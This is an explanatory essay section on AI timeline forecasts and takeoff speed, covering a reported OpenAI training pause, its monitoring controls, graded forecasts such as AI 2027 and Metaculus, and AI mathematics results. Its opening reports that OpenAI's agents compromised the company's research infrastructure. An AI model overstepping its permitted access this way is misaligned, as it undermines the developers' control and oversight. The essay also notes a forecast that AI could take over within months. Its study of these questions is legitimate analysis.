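Companies can also choose to slow the self-improvement loop, as OpenAI did in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that runs code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

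OpenAI also introduced permanent controls. If the new monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If that applied to everything a company did, and effective compute was growing tenfold a year, it would cause a one-time delay of about four weeks. Delays from safety measures of this kind are short compared with the years that separate many forecasts.

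The more surprising result was that other models' gain in computing power offset most of Astra's loss. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. One week at one company is little evidence, but researchers had an obvious reason to use idle chips.

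Competition makes a longer pause difficult. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Many people in the field still wanted a slowdown. More than 1,300 leaders and researchers at AI laboratories had signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* discusses the same subject.

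At a safety meeting that Conitzer attended in October, some people described the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company does better by starting self-improvement whatever its rivals do, though all would prefer that nobody did. Others at the meeting disagreed. The difference matters in practice because a company in a true Prisoner's Dilemma would carry on even if it knew that its rivals had stopped, while a company that would rather stop when its rivals do mainly needs proof that they have stopped.

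Anthropic puts itself in the second position. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verifying this would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also thinks a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up.

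How much a pause on the largest models would slow research depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones, which is also the unknown in the dispute over chips. If small experiments can teach researchers most of what they need, OpenAI kept most of its research going by moving chips to other models. If progress requires experiments close to the size of the largest models, the restrictions took away the scarce input, and moving the chips kept them in use but preserved much less of the research.

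## How the milestones and dated forecasts have turned out by December 2026

The dates for some of the predictions in this argument have already passed. These predictions refer to several kinds of milestone, some much easier to check than others.

### Definitions of AGI on platforms and panels

In 2020, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To qualify, one unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions and can send text, images and audio. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems from job interviews, and assemble a model car from written instructions. The car makes these criteria stricter in one respect than a definition based on cognitive tasks, because an AI could do every office job and still fail for lack of a capable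 robot. They are easier in other respects, since a system could pass a two-hour conversation without being able to hold down a job.

Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, according to The Decoder, a single system must, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and do the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture.

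The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Respondents forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the date depends on expert opinion as well as on AI.

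The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. "AGI by 2050" is a misleading summary because it ignores the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), about halfway between 2050 and the experts' upper quartile of 2065.

Survey answers also depend on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are over-represented.

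### How the medians moved

The table's March 2026 value for the Metaculus question comes from a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and Kokotajlo's medians are the ones Lifland recalled on AXRP.

| Forecaster and milestone | When they forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Early 2022 | October 2042 |
| | Early 2023 | January 2026 |
| | Mid 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Early 2025 or before | April 2030 |
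| | March 2026 | September 2032 |
| | Mid 2026 | November 2030 |
| | November 2026 | April 2030 |
| AI Impacts, machines better at every task | 2022 | 2060 |
| | 2023 | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | April 2025 | 2028 |
| | Early 2026 | 2030 |

Only one of these dates has passed. In early 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026. The forecasters had overreacted to the progress of 2022, though their earlier forecast of 2042 may prove to be much further off.

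Metaculus's latest median date for general AI is the same month as in its earliest snapshot, but the remaining wait has fallen from more than five years to less than three and a half. The earliest snapshot also gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. It didn't arrive by then, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, which implied a 75% chance that it wouldn't.

The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones can be longer than their median estimate of the time between them. On AXRP, Lifland put his medians for the Automated Coder and AGI three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Suppose automated coding is equally likely to take 2, 6 or 20 years, and the next step 0.5, 1.25 or 10. The median for the next step is 1.25 years, but the median of the nine possible totals is 12 years, which is 6 years after the median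 for automated coding. Subtracting published median dates can therefore make a takeoff look slower than forecasters expect.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A composite score doesn't need a definition of AGI. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index by fitting a curve to many benchmarks at once:

expected score = σ(a·(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve allows comparisons between models scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

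Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extended from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that trend would have reached about 168 by November 2026. The new record was about six points higher, which put it between five and six months ahead of the trend.

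The record rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, or 19 a year. AI Futures Project took 161 as the current score in mid-August, and the record rose 13 points over the next 12 weeks, a rate of 56 a year. The longer period is the better guide because the record jumps when companies release models. It suggests that growth is about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier trend.

AI Futures Project treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so a steady rise in the score means exponential growth in effective compute. If AI did all the research on a fixed supply of chips, the score would rise steadily over time at r = 1, accelerate at higher values and slow down at lower ones. The record therefore fits either a fast or a slow takeoff, and the useful evidence is whether the score keeps accelerating for reasons other than more chips.

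### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 is easier to check than most forecasts because it gave figures for dates only months away. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how long each change took with how long the scenario allowed. For example, AI 2027 predicted that a company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, about six months after publication, so progress on that measure ran at a third of the predicted pace.

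Progress ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. By July, they put the pace at about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

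| Measure and date | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China combines its AI projects, mid 2026 | Yes | No |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
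| Leading company's valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion on 4 December |

Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The September comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), an assessment from outside the group. The valuation is for Anthropic and is calculated from its first-day market value, reported by the Associated Press, and its 4 December share price, reported by Fortune.

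AI Futures Project also gave its own scenario's descriptions mostly favourable grades. As AI 2027 had predicted, AI agents for personal errands struggled to find users in 2025 while coding agents spread quickly. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind, and the group now estimates a gap of about seven months. But the group judged that leading companies were less secure against criminal hackers than the scenario had described, because they couldn't yet secure themselves against their own agents. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey it used as a measure showed no increase, although AI seemed far more prominent to the forecasters than a year earlier.

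In August, AI's contribution to software research was the measure furthest behind AI 2027's schedule, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, which was five months ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 projected a 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026, but only for software research. If software supplies half of all progress, that would speed up overall progress 1.45-fold.

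This large change in three months reflects a difference in measurement as much as a change in AI. The August grade used the group's own estimate of uplift, while the November grade used METR's tentative estimate for Anthropic.

A pace below 100% is also less of a failure than it appears, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built *AI 2027* around the year they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. At 80% of the scenario's pace, events forecast for October 2027 would happen in May 2028, which matches Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time, 2028. Lifland's dates were later still, so progress is ahead of his median forecast.

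The group's later forecasts will be harder to grade because, since August, it has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company deliberately slows development and a predicted date passes without the milestone, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd, who has written about AGI timelines since early 2025, concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own formal forecasts, made in August 2025 on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, were higher than most but still missed badly on two benchmarks.

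| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

He had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030. He was wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his numbers were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

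The panel repeated the mistake with more recent information. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

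But some forecasts were too high. In a survey on AI progress during 2025, which Epoch AI helped analyse, forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

The most publicized predictions did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 of them in September. Five had come due, and one of those had come true when AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete and, with deadlines in 2025, that it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and become smarter than any human.

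The ledger consists of predictions chosen for being high-profile, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general. The misses also vary in size. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, so the prediction was at least eight months late even at one of the companies most enthusiastic about AI. Todd found that people who interpreted AI executives' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done quite well.

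The State of AI Report, an annual review, has the longest record, with 69 of its own predictions graded since 2018. It rates 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made, because a forecaster who predicts only unlikely events should be wrong most of the time.

Forecasters generally underestimated how well AI would do on tests with clear answers and how much customers would pay for it. The predictions that came too early were mostly about AI replacing people. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by December 2026.

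### Mathematics ahead of schedule

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance of a solution by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

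OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 23 November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The proofs show that the permanent of a matrix can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, although the similar-looking determinant can. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important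 in his field so far that year.

AI systems succeeded on problems that need a new idea within months of scoring highly on hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two. The short gap weakens the argument that AI trained on checkable problems can only recombine known solutions.

AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. An AI can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and discard the failures, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions that a computer can verify line by line. Neither is possible when an AI chooses a company's next research project. In September 2026, the month AI solved Navier–Stokes, Anthropic still rated its best model well below its own researchers.

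### The order in which the stages arrived

AlphaEvolve had reached OpenAI's fourth level, "innovators", by May 2025 if aiding invention is enough to qualify. If the level requires major discoveries, the clearest example so far is AI's work in mathematics in 2026.

On either reading, innovation came before continual learning, if continual learning means learning a job over months as a person does. By the loosest definition, which includes saved notes, continual learning came first, because products with memory were on sale well before 2026. But there is no sign in the proofs that AI needed to learn on the job. A model can keep everything it discovers while working on a single theorem in its context window or notes, and a mathematician's most important knowledge, unlike the habits of one insurance office, is in textbooks.

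| Stage | Marker | Reached | Meaning for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | OpenAI releases o1 | September 2024 | Sped up progress, but fits both views |
| Agents | 80% time horizon of about 3 hours | May 2026 | Earlier than most forecasters expected, but fits both views |
| Innovation | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | September 2026 | Far ahead of surveys, in a field where answers can be checked |
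| AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic moves about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | October 2026 | Favours a fast takeoff if the speed-up keeps growing |
| Continual learning | AI learns a job over months as well as a person | Not reached | Earlier stages didn't depend on it |
| Automated research | A company would do better without its human researchers | Not reached | The time from here to superintelligence is the main dispute |
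| Whole organisations | AI does the work of a large company | Not reached | Would affect output more than any earlier stage |

OpenAI's order has held up so far. The four-stage roadmap has held up less well, because AI began to speed up its own development while continual learning was still missing. People who think continual learning is essential can reply that AI hasn't fully automated research either, and may not be able to until it can learn from its work. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by AI Futures Project, are some evidence against this. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, although only on tasks whose outcome could be verified.

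Patel, who argued that AI needs continual learning, has also shortened his timeline. Mowshowitz reported in November that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously expected even human-level learning on the job to arrive around 2030 at the earliest.

The order of the stages also depends on how reliable an AI must be to count as having reached one. In November, the month of the Riemann proof, the best models still fell short when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. If the agent stage requires AI that a small organisation can trust with ordinary assignments, then the innovator stage came first. A list of stages doesn't show this, because each stage began long before AI became reliable at it.

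### Figures that separate fast from slow

Growth in computing power is consistent with both slow and fast takeoffs. A slow takeoff needs a continuing supply of new chips, while a fast one driven by software can begin with the chips a company already has. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

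Growth in chip supply has slowed, so if scores on the Capabilities Index are rising faster, better software is a likely explanation. A leading company could also have taken a larger share of the world's chips, or given more of its chips to its researchers, as Tadepalli suspects Anthropic did.

A year from now, the index should be more useful for telling steady growth from acceleration. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 188 in November 2027, and at 19 it would reach 193. If the annual rise grew again by the same proportion as from 14 to 19, to about 26 points, the record would reach 200. One exceptional model could still blur the difference, but several releases in a row near the highest of these projections would be hard to reconcile with steady growth.

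Economic growth is little help in judging the forecasts at this stage. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios. At that rate output would double in about 16 years. Part of the growth came from building data centres, which adds to output before any AI runs in them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

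These numbers are far below the roughly 19% annual growth over four years that Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires. But the AI industry is still too small to raise growth that much. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American output. AI Futures Project estimates that a leading company's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. If the combined revenue grew sixfold a year, it would equal 2% of output after one year and 12% after two, so even growth this fast could be nearly invisible in the national statistics until 2028.

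Economic growth will be a better test once AI can replace human researchers. Christiano expected AI somewhat worse than AGI to transform the economy first. If AI takes over research in 2027 while output is still growing at 4% or 5%, that prediction will have been wrong about the economy. It could still be right about capabilities, since AI was already speeding up research in 2026 without a sudden jump past human level. Davidson's model, in which research speeds up well before full automation, fits the past year better than Good's account or Yudkowsky's.

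The size of one company's lead also bears on the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. AI 2027 gave its leading company an advantage of three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found a gap of at most about two months between the top American companies. A reader of their assessment doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead at different things. This favours Hanson, who expected a community of competitors to advance together. A self-amplifying loop at one company would widen its lead over the others, and so far there is little evidence of that. METR measured a smaller acceleration once it included other developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic's lead is growing, but METR also had less dramatic explanations.

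Researchers often disagree about what such measurements imply even when they accept the numbers. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that tried to establish these implications in advance. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Such forecasts can reveal disagreements about takeoff years before a takeoff would resolve them.

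Christiano's view of the near future has become much more urgent. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. This is one of the few dated forecasts by a leading takeoff theorist, and it runs to late 2027.
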